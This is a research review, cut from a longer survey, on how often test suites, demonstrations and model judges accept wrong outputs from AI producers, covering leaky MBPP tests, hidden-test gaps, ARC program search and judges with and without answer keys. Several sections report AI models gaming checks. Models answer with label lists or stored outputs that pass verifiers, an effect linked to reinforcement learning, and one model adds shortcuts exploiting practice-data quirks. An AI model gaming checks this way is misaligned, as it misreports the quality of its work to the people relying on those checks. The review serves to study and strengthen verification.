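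The tests that the AlphaCode researchers added to the dataset also rejected correct programs. Their hand check could not reveal this because it covered only accepted programs. Chambon and colleagues cite a later audit, *CodeContests+*, which found that only 67% of the tests made by altering existing inputs were valid. On more than 4,000 problems, the dataset's tests rejected nearly all correct programs.

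### When the larger suite is wrong

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) investigated how many of the programs that fail a larger test suite are really wrong. For each task in MBPP, Zhang drew 16 programs from a small Qwen model and ran them on the original tests, about three per task, and on the roughly 105 per task added by MBPP+, the EvalPlus extension. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. This is again the share of accepted programs that are wrong, with the extra tests as ground truth.

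Zhang then trained the model on 250 of the tasks, with five runs that rewarded passing the original tests and five that rewarded passing the extra tests. During training, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang classified all of these programs under written rules, and only 1,342 of them, or 48%, contained a verified error (95% interval, 36% to 60%). In most of the others, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a convention that the task did not state, or hit a time or memory limit.

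An early version of the rules put the share of real errors at 69%. The share fell as Zhang found more reasons to excuse a program, which shows how much the answer depends on looking at individual cases. In two other model families the share was 45% and 63%. An average that gives each task equal weight puts the share at 81%, which suggests that defective extra tests are concentrated in a few tasks that produced many of the 2,821 programs. Applying the 48% to the original 15.30% would put the share of programs that were actually wrong at about 7%, but this estimate is rough because the two figures describe different sets of programs.

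The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the version trained on the extra tests. On 292 tasks held out from training, the extra-test version scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), and both versions improved on the starting model by roughly two points. The weaker original tests therefore inflated the reward, but training on them instead of the extra tests had no detectable effect on skill.

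Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. Samples from the untrained models contained the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. On the task with the largest persistent group of real errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no sign that the model was copying test values. When a right and a wrong program both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. However, in about 12% of the batches in which at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training on those batches favored wrong programs.

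The arithmetic checker described earlier, which had a flaw triggered by the word "python", led to a much worse result. That flaw worked the same way on every task where it appeared, so the model could learn to exploit it. The gaps in MBPP's tests reward a different mistake on each task, so learning to exploit one probably helps little with the others. Zhang's models were small, though, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted only 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps in two of the families showed no growth either, but in one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

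The leak was also easy to locate before training, because the tasks where the original tests accepted the most suspect programs were largely the same before and during training (rank correlation 0.80). Zhang estimates that repairing the tests of 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the suspect rewards, although some of the repairs would have to be made to the extra tests.

### Showing the tests to the producer

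A visible test suite may become a weaker check once the producer has used it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, using 31 Python tasks in which a program must work and resist a particular kind of attack. Each task has visible and hidden tests for both function and security. The researchers split the tests by type of behaviour or attack so that the hidden tests would not closely copy the visible ones.

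Four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, with five attempts per task, though not every model did every task. Each condition in the table covers 465 programs. The last column shows the share of accepted programs that failed the hidden tests.

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of those, failed a hidden test | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
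| Task text and all visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| Task text, then full logs of failed visible tests | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
| Task text, then short reports of failed visible tests | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

Models wrote better programs when they saw the visible tests in advance. The share of programs passing every hidden test rose by 19.3 percentage points on average, and it rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. But passing the visible tests became weaker evidence that a program would pass the hidden ones. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 11 tasks from the CodeGuard+ benchmark. When the model saw only the task text, 6 of its 55 programs failed a hidden test, and the visible tests rejected all six. When it saw the visible tests first, all 55 programs passed them, but 10 failed a hidden test. The visible tests' false-acceptance rate, which is the share of programs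 failing a hidden test that the visible tests accepted, therefore rose from zero to 100%.

The last two rows of the table start from the same programs as the first row. Programs that passed at the first attempt stayed as they were, and the model could revise the others up to twice. Revision produced 147 additional passes, of which 37 or 38 failed a hidden test, depending on the form of the feedback. About a quarter of the revised programs that passed were therefore wrong, compared with 5.6% of those that passed at the first attempt. Some of this difference must come from the tasks, since a failed first attempt suggests a harder task, as in the resampling model of the previous section. Some may also come from fitting the program to the tests that had failed, but the two effects can't be separated in this study.

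One of the accepted programs, meant to validate web addresses, passed every visible check but failed three groups of hidden tests, which involved deep subdomains, user information in the address, and encoded separators. A simple function can fail in all three ways. For example, a function meant to accept only links to bank.example might check whether the address begins with "bank.example" after the protocol. It would accept an ordinary link to bank.example and reject one to evil.example, so it would pass a visible suite of such cases.

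The function also accepts bank.example.evil.example, which belongs to the owner of evil.example because the owner of a domain controls its subdomains. It accepts bank.example@evil.example, in which everything before the @ sign is a user name and the browser connects to evil.example. It also accepts bank.example%40evil.example, where %40 is the encoded form of the @ sign, so another program that decodes the address before opening it could connect to evil.example too. The function makes all three mistakes because it compares characters instead of working out which host the address names, and none of the ordinary links would reveal this flaw. Further rounds of feedback would not help either, because a program that passes every visible test produces no error message to learn from.

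The individual percentages are uncertain because the study has only 31 tasks. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests could also have faults. For two of the three benchmarks, the researchers built them with help from language models, although three doctoral students reviewed them.

### A filter that hardly used its hidden tests

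Hidden tests added almost nothing in a recent experiment by Farrag, who repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen in which language models reviewed short programs by reading them. Jin and Chen found that the models rejected more correct programs when asked to explain the fault and propose a fix, and they designed a filter to undo unjustified rejections.

The filter checks the reviewer's proposed fix by running the original program and the fixed version on a set of tests and on inputs that another language model has generated. If the two versions give the same output on every generated input, the fix has changed nothing that matters, and the filter reverses the rejection. It also reverses the rejection if the fixed version fails where the original works.

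Six models reviewed the programs, and Farrag ran the filter with different sets of tests. The table gives the resulting error rates.

| Tests available to the filter | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Hidden tests | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Public examples | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Tests as originally released, with MBPP's never run | 9.1% | 1.5% |

The false-rejection rate differed by 0.1 percentage points between hidden tests and public examples, and the false-acceptance rate was the same. One of the 195 rejections of correct programs depended on which set was used.

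The design gave hidden tests little chance to affect decisions. The hidden tests for all 91 MBPP tasks were identical to the public ones, and 34 of the 40 tasks from QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with bugs, had no hidden tests. Only the HumanEval tasks had additional hidden checks, and these did not change any decisions.

The tests were also only partly responsible for the filter's results. Of the 62 rejections that the filter reversed with hidden tests, 39 were reversed by comparing the two versions on the generated inputs, which were the same whichever tests the filter used. The last row of the table supports this. The code released with the original study defined MBPP's tests but never ran them, so the filter had no working tests on those tasks, yet its overall results were only slightly worse. The generated inputs were new evidence and, much like the publicly drawn tests in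 the previous section, did not have to be secret, because the program and its fix already existed when the filter ran them.

In Farrag's main comparison, the model that generated the inputs had seen an example test that could contain information missing from the task text. Farrag therefore added a version in which the model saw little beyond the examples in the task. The false-rejection rate was again 8.6%. Of the 18 decisions that differed from those in the hidden-test version, nine differed in each direction.

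The reviewers had already caught about 99% of the buggy programs, and the tests served only to reconsider rejections. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about using a test suite alone to decide whether to accept a program.

Farrag's study also shows that large suites can pass incorrect programs, the opposite of the fault Zhang found. The 424 programs labelled correct had passed the strongest public tests available for their tasks, which for some tasks were only three assertions. Further checks, many prompted by the reviewers' objections, showed that 79 of these programs failed on some valid input. Twenty-nine of them failed only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for its type. Others failed on negative numbers or repeated values. In 64 rejections, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on a valid input, and the task text supported the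 fix in 57 of them. Many apparent false rejections were therefore correct. More faults may remain, since Farrag searched mostly among programs that a reviewer had rejected.

### When the hidden cases are harder

A program that fails a valid pass/fail hidden test is wrong. Many engineering tasks instead have a continuous score, such as speed or cost, and a lower score on hidden cases is harder to interpret. In *OWE-Bench*, 14 models worked on long engineering tasks with some cases provided, and graders scored their work on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, the average score was 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, which is a difference between averages and not an error rate.

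Overfitting may not explain the whole 18-point gap, because the gap depended heavily on how the benchmark's designers chose the hidden cases. On the nine tasks where they drew the provided and hidden cases in the same way, the gap averaged 10.6 points, and on five of those tasks it was at most 3.1. Where they deliberately made the hidden cases different, it averaged 23.8 points. Much of that average came from two tasks with gaps of 67 to 70 points. One asks for a method of detecting faults in machine bearings that works on unfamiliar machines, and the other for a method of filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. Without these two tasks, the average falls to 9.0. A fault-detection method could lose many points on an unfamiliar type of machine even if its designer had never tuned it to the provided data.

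A fixed reference design helps to separate the effect of harder hidden cases from the effect of overfitting. Suppose an agent's design scores 85 on the provided cases and 60 on the hidden ones, while a reference design that nobody tuned to the provided cases scores 90 and 75. The reference's 15-point drop measures how much harder the hidden cases are for an untuned design. The agent's design drops 25 points, so 10 points remain to be explained. If the reference had also been tuned to the provided cases, part of its drop would come from overfitting, and the comparison would hide some of the agent's overfitting.

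The remaining gap may have a cause other than overfitting. In the concrete-building task described earlier, building size has more weight in the hidden set, so an agent that is worse at designing large buildings would lose more than the reference even if it had not fitted anything to the examples. Comparing the agent with the reference corrects only for difficulty that affects both equally.

Comparing models on the same cases also partly controls for difficulty. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median of the other models, and harder cases alone don't explain that difference. Its work on two tasks provides more direct evidence. In a database task, it added shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data. In a task that involved turning drawings into three-dimensional parts, its best attempt rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two hidden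 parts of the same kinds.

On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Since the graders test whether the software still works before they score its speed, many of these attempts were probably incorrect programs, not just slower ones. The visible scores were still useful for choosing among attempts. Across all 21 tasks, picking the best of eight attempts by visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick. This was about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the best hidden score, though on the software tasks the share was only a third.

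## Rules inferred from a few worked examples

Most of the programs in the previous section came with a written description of what they should do. Puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) usually have only two to five worked examples, called demonstrations. Each is a pair of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

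A solver can also answer with a program that carries out the rule. To check it, the verifier runs the program on the first grid of each demonstration and compares the result with the second. A program that gets every cell of every demonstration right fits the public evidence perfectly, but it is right only if it also produces the correct output for the new grid, which is private information.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which the least common shape turns red and all the others turn blue. In the first two demonstrations, the least common shape is also the rightmost one. The most common wrong answer people gave matched a rule that turns the rightmost shape red, which the third demonstration contradicts. If the puzzle had included only the first two demonstrations, a program following that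 rule would have fitted all the evidence.

In ARC, a "wrong" rule is one that the puzzle's designer did not intend. LeGris and colleagues call rules that fit every demonstration but miss the test answer "arguably equally valid". Stating the intended rule in one sentence would eliminate nearly all of them. ARC error rates therefore reflect how ambiguous a few examples can be, and they don't apply to programming tasks with a written specification.

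### Programs that fit and fail

*The Price of an Explanation* measures how often programs that fit the demonstrations are wrong on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder version of the benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the programs using a library of 91 grid operations. An evolutionary search then altered and recombined them, guided by the demonstrations and never by the test answers.

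The search found a program that fit the demonstrations for 106 puzzles, but its submissions solved at most 68. The submitted programs therefore failed the held-out test on at least 38 of the 106 puzzles, or 36%, which is the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, counted by puzzle. ARC allows two attempts per test grid, so a verifier that accepted only one program per puzzle could not have done better. The false-acceptance rate, the share of failures that passed the check, is higher, at 73% or more, because the search failed on at least 52 puzzles and checking programs against the demonstrations caught only the 14 for which it found no fitting program.

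Most of these failures happened because every program that fit the examples was wrong. When the researchers drew 16 programs per puzzle without any search, between 102 and 106 puzzles had a program that fit, but only 71 or 72 had one that was also right. That left at least 30 puzzles with only wrong programs to choose from. On another 8 to 11 puzzles, a right program was available but a wrong one was chosen.

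Stopping at the first program that fit the demonstrations saved 73% of the model calls but reduced the average number of solved puzzles from 66.3 to 56.0. Stopping only after finding two fitting programs that disagreed on the test grid saved 38% of the calls without reducing that average. A verifier can use such a disagreement even without the test answer, because at most one of the two programs can be right, so the demonstrations do not determine the rule.

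The researchers also trained a classifier to pick the program most likely to be right. On held-out data, it ranked right programs above wrong ones at least 95% of the time. It changed the submission in 41% of the evolutionary search's runs but left the number of solved puzzles at about 55.5. When it chose among programs that the model had written independently, it added 4.4 solved puzzles. Agreement among independent programs is a sign that their answer is right. The search produces close variants of the same program, which tend to agree whether they are right or wrong, and checks with shared blind spots fail for a similar reason.

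The check almost never rejected a right answer. In each experimental condition of 120 puzzles, between zero and two programs gave the right test output without reproducing the demonstrations. This is expected because the intended rule reproduces the demonstrations by design, so the check can reject a right answer only when a wrong program produced it by luck.

The model could often infer the intended answer even when its programs followed another rule. When it gave output grids directly, with 12 samples per test grid and a majority vote, it solved 93 puzzles. Of these, 28 were not solved by any run using the grid operations, although for 27 of the 28 some run had found a program that fitted every demonstration. The gap was wider with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved about 110 puzzles directly and 67 to 73 with sampled programs. Both models may have seen the public puzzles in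 training, but the 36% probably reflects how these models write programs as well as how ambiguous the puzzles are.

### The effect of searching for a fit

Wrong answers produced without such a search rarely fit every demonstration. LeGris and colleagues took thousands of wrong answers that people had given to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and looked for rules that would produce them. For each answer, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found such programs for 49% of the answers, then ran those programs on the demonstrations.

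Only 1.7% of the explained errors corresponded to rules that fitted every demonstration. Another 20.9% fitted some of them, often only the first ones on the screen, which suggests that people stopped checking early. If people had submitted these rules as programs, checking them against the demonstrations would have wrongly accepted 1.7%. For AI models, on a set of 56 puzzles, this false-acceptance rate ranged from 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort to 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen was much more accurate, so this is another case in which a stronger producer's remaining mistakes were harder to catch. These rates cover only the errors that the method could explain, and a person may have had a different rule in mind.

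The puzzles in *The Price of an Explanation* were harder, but the search probably accounts for much of the difference between these rates and 73%. A search that keeps altering programs until one fits the demonstrations removes only the mistakes that the demonstrations can expose.

An earlier paper, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the demonstrations in ARC-AGI-1 failed the test. This figure is not directly comparable with the 36% because it counts programs instead of puzzles, so easy puzzles, for which a model writes many fitting programs, count for more. About half of the failures came from puzzles on which most fitting programs gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have removed them.

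### Exact on the observed cases, wrong on new ones

Logic puzzles show the same gap, and they allow very different producers to be compared under an identical check. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses tasks that present several small "worlds", each a set of objects with properties and relations. Some objects in each world are labelled, and the solver must write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. A program can check the formula completely on these worlds because each has finitely many objects. Once the solver had settled on a formula, Batzoglou tested it on up to five new worlds, labelled by the hidden formula that had generated the task.

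The table shows results on 300 tasks. Two of the producers use Z3, an automated logic solver, without a language model. The last column is the share of formulas that fitted the observed worlds but failed on at least one new world.

| Producer | Fits all observed worlds | Also right on all new worlds | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 with a general grammar | 41.3% | 14.0% | 66% |
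| Z3 with specialised templates | 59.7% | 54.3% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 17.3% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.3% | 35.7% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3% | 45.3% | 31% |

The wrong share runs from 9% to 66%, even though every row uses the same check and the same tasks. The specialised solver first tries formula templates written for this benchmark, so its guesses resemble the hidden formulas. When the evidence leaves many rules open, a perfect fit is about as reliable as the producer's tendency to guess the right kind of rule. The wrong shares are slightly inflated because six tasks had no new worlds and were counted as failures. They may also miss some errors, because five worlds from the same generator can fail to expose a formula that is wrong only in rare cases.

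On a harder subset of 64 tasks, six models on average fitted the observed worlds in 59.4% of cases and were right on the new worlds in 23.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol fitted the observed worlds most often, in 89.1% of cases, and was right on the new ones in 32.8%.

The language models in these comparisons used Batzoglou's method, which shows the model its best formula so far and the objects that formula misclassifies, and tries automatic repairs. Compared with repeating the original prompt, this feedback helped the models fit the observed worlds much more than it helped them find rules that held in new worlds. On the harder subset, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate rose from 56.2% to 81.2% on the observed worlds, but only from 28.1% to 32.8% on the new ones. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 37.5% to 51.6% on the observed worlds and fell from 25.0% to 18.8% on the new ones. Part of the reason may be that the tasks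 solved only with feedback were harder to begin with.

Many of the false formulas are long because they treat the observed worlds case by case. In the analysis of formula size, every formula no longer than the hidden one was right on all the new worlds, while at most 1.7% of those more than 25 symbols longer were. One 762-symbol formula failed on all five new worlds. An automatic simplifier reduced it to 16 symbols without changing any of its predictions on the observed worlds, and the short version was right on all five new worlds.

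That case was exceptional. Across the 300 tasks and all the models, simplifying the formulas raised the share that were right on every new world only from 30.4% to 33.6%. When two formulas for the same task were both longer than the hidden one, the shorter had no reliable advantage, and a verifier would not know the hidden formula's length anyway.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced ARC, François Chollet doubted that the simplest fitting program would generalise well. The human errors give this doubt some support. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, programs edited to reproduce people's wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct programs, while the same editing procedure shortened programs by only 5% when its target was the correct answer. However, most of these shorter programs failed at least one demonstration, so a verifier that first checked them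 against the demonstrations would have rejected them.

More examples help more dependably. On 21 training puzzles, *MADIL* (2025), a program-search system for ARC, found solutions that fit the demonstrations but were wrong. The risk grew with fewer demonstrations and with larger expressions. This agrees with the earlier bound for choosing among many candidates, since allowing longer rules adds candidates. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose programs and kept the one with the fewest errors on examples set aside for that choice. With 200 labelled examples per task instead of a handful, this method often recovered the exact rule for tasks such as recognising prime numbers.

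### Answers that list the labels

Some answers fit the examples without stating any rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a minimal logical rule that explains the direction. In their simplest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead answer "train0 goes east". A checker that only compares predicted directions with the true ones accepts both answers.

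Helff and colleagues exposed such lists by renaming every train and car, but not colours or other attributes, and running the same answer on the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works because it never mentions a particular train, but the list fails because the renamed task has no train0. The check also catches lists written in the form of a general rule, such as one by GPT-5 that named particular cars.

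The renamed task contains no new facts about trains, so this check relies only on the producer being unable to predict the names. The names do not need to be secret if the verifier draws them after the producer has answered.

Each difficulty level had 250 tasks. At the hardest level, GPT-5 Nano gave answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one on 184 tasks (74%), and it found a rule that survived renaming on only 3%, so about 96% of its answers that the original check accepted were wrong. GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort had 59 wrong answers accepted by the original check and got 44% of the tasks right, so about 35% of its accepted answers were wrong. GPT-5 had only one wrong answer accepted.

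The problem got worse with more reasoning effort. At the hardest level, GPT-5 Mini's count rose from 0 at low effort to 18 at medium and 59 at high. Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because no model trained without this method showed it. However, the OpenAI models are only presumed to have been trained this way, and two of the three Olmo models that were also produced no lists. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed one. The first copy's scores on the two checks began to differ after about 250 steps and were 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10, after 500. The second copy's scores stayed together.

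A rule can pass the renamed check and still not be the intended one. In the example with two trains, "carries no blue car" fits as well as "carries a red car", and both pass after renaming. Only a new train, such as one with a green car, could separate them. The 96% and 35% therefore include only answers that depend on names, and some of the rules that passed may also be wrong. A plain list is easier to catch than such a rule, because the task text specifies a rule and a careful reader could reject the list from the public evidence alone.

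*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes similar programs on ARC, which measure the size of the input grid and return a stored output for that size. These programs reproduce the demonstrations but distort majority votes among candidate programs. The researchers removed them by checking whether any output a program computed was also written out in its code.

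### Replaying a recorded game

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark, are games. The player has to discover the rules by making moves, and every move counts towards the score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games. One version had to write a program that simulates the game, and was told to replay all its recorded moves in it after every change to the program. Every cell of the simulated screen had to match the recorded one.

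A match shows only that the program agrees with moves the agent has already made. Rodionov says that a match does not show that the program is correct in situations the agent has not yet seen. A mismatch, though, is firm evidence that the program is wrong and shows the agent where to revise it.

The version with replay scored highest in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. It beat an otherwise similar version without replay by 0.62 to 8.56 points on a 100-point scale, and its computing cost was 1.82 to 3.26 times that of the version that kept only written notes. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.97 and 98.77 with replay at two effort levels, compared with 92.34 and 95.97 with notes, but it came out after the games were public. The replay version also received ready-made templates and tools, so replay may not account for its whole advantage. The scores measure how well the models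 played, not how often a simulation that passed the replay was wrong about the next move.

The agent, unlike someone solving a fixed puzzle, can get new evidence by making another move, which tests the simulation on a case it was not fitted to. The replay version's workspace contained a program that predicted the result of each planned move, made the move, and stopped if the prediction was wrong, but none of the agent's instructions mentioned this program.

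## Model judges with and without an answer key

Developers often ask another language model to judge whether a model's essays, exam answers and code without a full test suite are right. To measure how much private information helps such a judge, researchers have it score the same outputs under different conditions, for example with and without an answer key. The judge and the outputs stay the same, so any change in the error rates must come from the prompt. Researchers sometimes change the judge's instructions along with the key, in which case the key may not account for the whole change.

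### Reading code without the hidden tests

Dong's experiments with short Python programs tested a judge that had no answer key. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110 failed the hidden ones. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the task description, the visible tests and the program, but not the hidden tests. It rejected a program if it rated any problem it found as serious enough to block the code. Dong registered the hypotheses and stopping rules before the first model call.

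A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight independent readings, any one of which could reject a program, caught 30.0% (95% interval, 20% to 41%), leaving a false-acceptance rate of 70%. They also rejected 16.0% of a sample of 150 correct programs. Eight readings would have caught about 60% of the faulty programs if each reading had a 10.7% chance of catching any given one, but they tended to catch the same ones. At these rates, auditing all 1,020 programs would remove 33 faulty ones and about 146 correct ones. The share of accepted programs that are faulty would fall only from 10.8% to 9.2%.

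Both error rates depend heavily on the auditor's instructions and on what counts as a rejection. Adding a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the share of faulty programs the auditor caught by 30.9 percentage points, but also raised the share of correct programs it rejected by 20.7 points. A stronger model from the producer's own company blocked only 3.6% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of the correct ones. It often raised a concern about a faulty program but graded it as minor. When Dong counted every finding, including minor ones, that model caught 59.1% of the faulty programs and rejected 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for the original auditor. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ability.

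Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two raters judged that 44 of these (77%) depended on behaviour that the task description didn't specify. For example, a task might ask for the average of a list without saying what to return for an empty one, while a hidden test expects zero. An auditor can't tell from the description that a program that raises an error instead counts as wrong.

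This rating is weak evidence, because both raters were language models, one of them was the agent that ran the study, and Dong added the analysis after seeing the results. Unsettled behaviour also did not always lead to a miss. When Dong extended the audit to six families, at least one reading flagged 43 of the 68 faulty programs where the raters saw this problem. Still, if the ratings are roughly right, much of the 70% reflects missing information more than careless reading, and some of the "faulty" programs are reasonable answers to an incomplete task.

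In a companion study of scientific code, Dong changed only the task text. Each program carried out one step of a research problem, and the auditor saw no tests. When the text opened with the whole problem, the auditor accepted 12.3% of the faulty programs and rejected 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the text named the step as the thing to deliver, the auditor accepted 27.2% of the faulty programs and rejected 36.0% of the correct ones.

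### Stronger producers make less visible mistakes

A judge without a key also has more trouble checking answers from better producers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each judge saw the problem and a worked solution, wrote out its own reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers used the answer keys only to score the verdicts. They compared error detection only on problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

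In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held across all three subjects and for nearly all the judges.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is coherent but wrong. A separate model that looked for surface errors found fewer in stronger models' solutions, which supports this explanation.

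A judge's false-acceptance rate can greatly affect how much checking helps a user. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, and one producer is right half the time. If the judge also accepts 32% of wrong answers, checking lowers the share of wrong answers the user receives from 50% to 24%. If another producer is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its wrong answers, checking lowers that share only from 20% to 17%. A better judge does not necessarily help. When the producer was strong, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge added little because both missed most of the errors. These models are now old, but the researchers found the same pattern with reasoning models and a larger Qwen model.

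Problem difficulty mainly affected how judges treated correct answers, which they rejected more often on hard problems. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging, and their own solution is more often wrong on hard problems. The judge's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

### When the judge writes its own key

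If judges solve the problem anyway, a developer might ask them to solve it first and use their answer as a key. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do Before You Judge*, with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Without a key, the judges accepted too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. On grade-school mathematics, the excess was at most 7 points.

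Lin and colleagues found that judges seemed much better at judging questions they could answer themselves mostly because the producer could usually answer those questions too, and judges are generally better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. Giving judges their own answers as a reference raised the correlation between answering well and judging well by an average of 0.35. A self-written key therefore makes a judge more dependable on questions it can answer, but it gives the judge no new evidence.

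The weakness of an answer key that the judge generates itself is clearest when the judge also produced the answer being checked. In *Verification Mirage*, six small vision models checked their own answers to questions about medical images and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. For 1,503 wrong answers, the researchers had the same models answer the question again without seeing their first attempt. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and about 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. When the researchers used agreement with the new answer as the test for acceptance, the false acceptance rate rose to about 90%.

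Having different models check one another helps somewhat. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. The models also preferred their own correct answers, but this preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers.

Judging is much easier with a real answer key. To score the experiment, the researchers gave a text-only judge the question, the official answer and the model's answer, but not the image. It agreed with a human expert on 98 of 100 answers. The expert was also comparing answers with the key, so this shows that the judge can match answers reliably, not that the official answers were medically correct.

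### Marking physics with a true and a false key

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five model judges mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The judges marked the same answers with a correct key, a false key and no key. For the false key, another model altered the official solution in a simple way, for instance by multiplying the result by ten or flipping its sign. Three human markers, who had the official solutions, set the reference marks.

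The table shows the average distance between a judge's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. The last row uses the average of the five judges' marks.

| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
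| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| All five combined | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Every judge's error fell when it had the official solution, but no judge was as accurate as the individual human markers, whose marks differed from the reference by 0.051 on average. Part of the improvement may have come from the prompt's wording, because the prompt with the solution also included an instruction to be strict.

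These marking errors are not false-acceptance rates, but other results in the study show where the key helped. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the combined error was 0.079 without the official solution and 0.084 with it. The whole improvement therefore came from the other answers, on which the error must have fallen from about 0.19 to 0.08. Without the solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had marked zero, compared with only two when the judges had it. One of the 13 gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4.2 million newtons. The official answer was 28 million because it included the pressure of the air above the water, which a judge without the key could easily overlook.

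The opposite mistake became slightly more common. Without the solution, all five judges gave no marks to nine answers that deserved full marks, and with it they did so for 12. One question was how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected 9.361. A key helps judges catch wrong numbers, but it can also lead them to reject a correct number that is written differently.

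When given the false solution, the judges mostly used it as the marking standard, and many correct answers lost nearly all their marks. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer. A false key causes a false rejection whenever the judge follows it and the producer is right. It causes false acceptances mainly when the producer makes the same mistake as the key, which is much less likely unless the producer and the key share a source.

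### Judges that override the key

Other judges go wrong by ignoring the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the official answer to each of a set of factual questions with a different one, then told 13 judges to grade answers against the key they were given. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and its key was changed from Shere Khan to "Bing Russell". An answer naming Bing Russell should therefore have passed, but a judge that reasoned step by step rejected it on the grounds that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

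The table gives the results on one set of trivia questions, NQ-Open, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person. An answer counts as right here if it matches the key, even when the key's answer is absurd.

| Judge | Accepts a wrong answer, original key | Accepts an answer that contradicts the replaced key | Rejects an answer that matches the replaced key |
|---|---|---|---|
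| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 8.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 8.2% | 49.7% |
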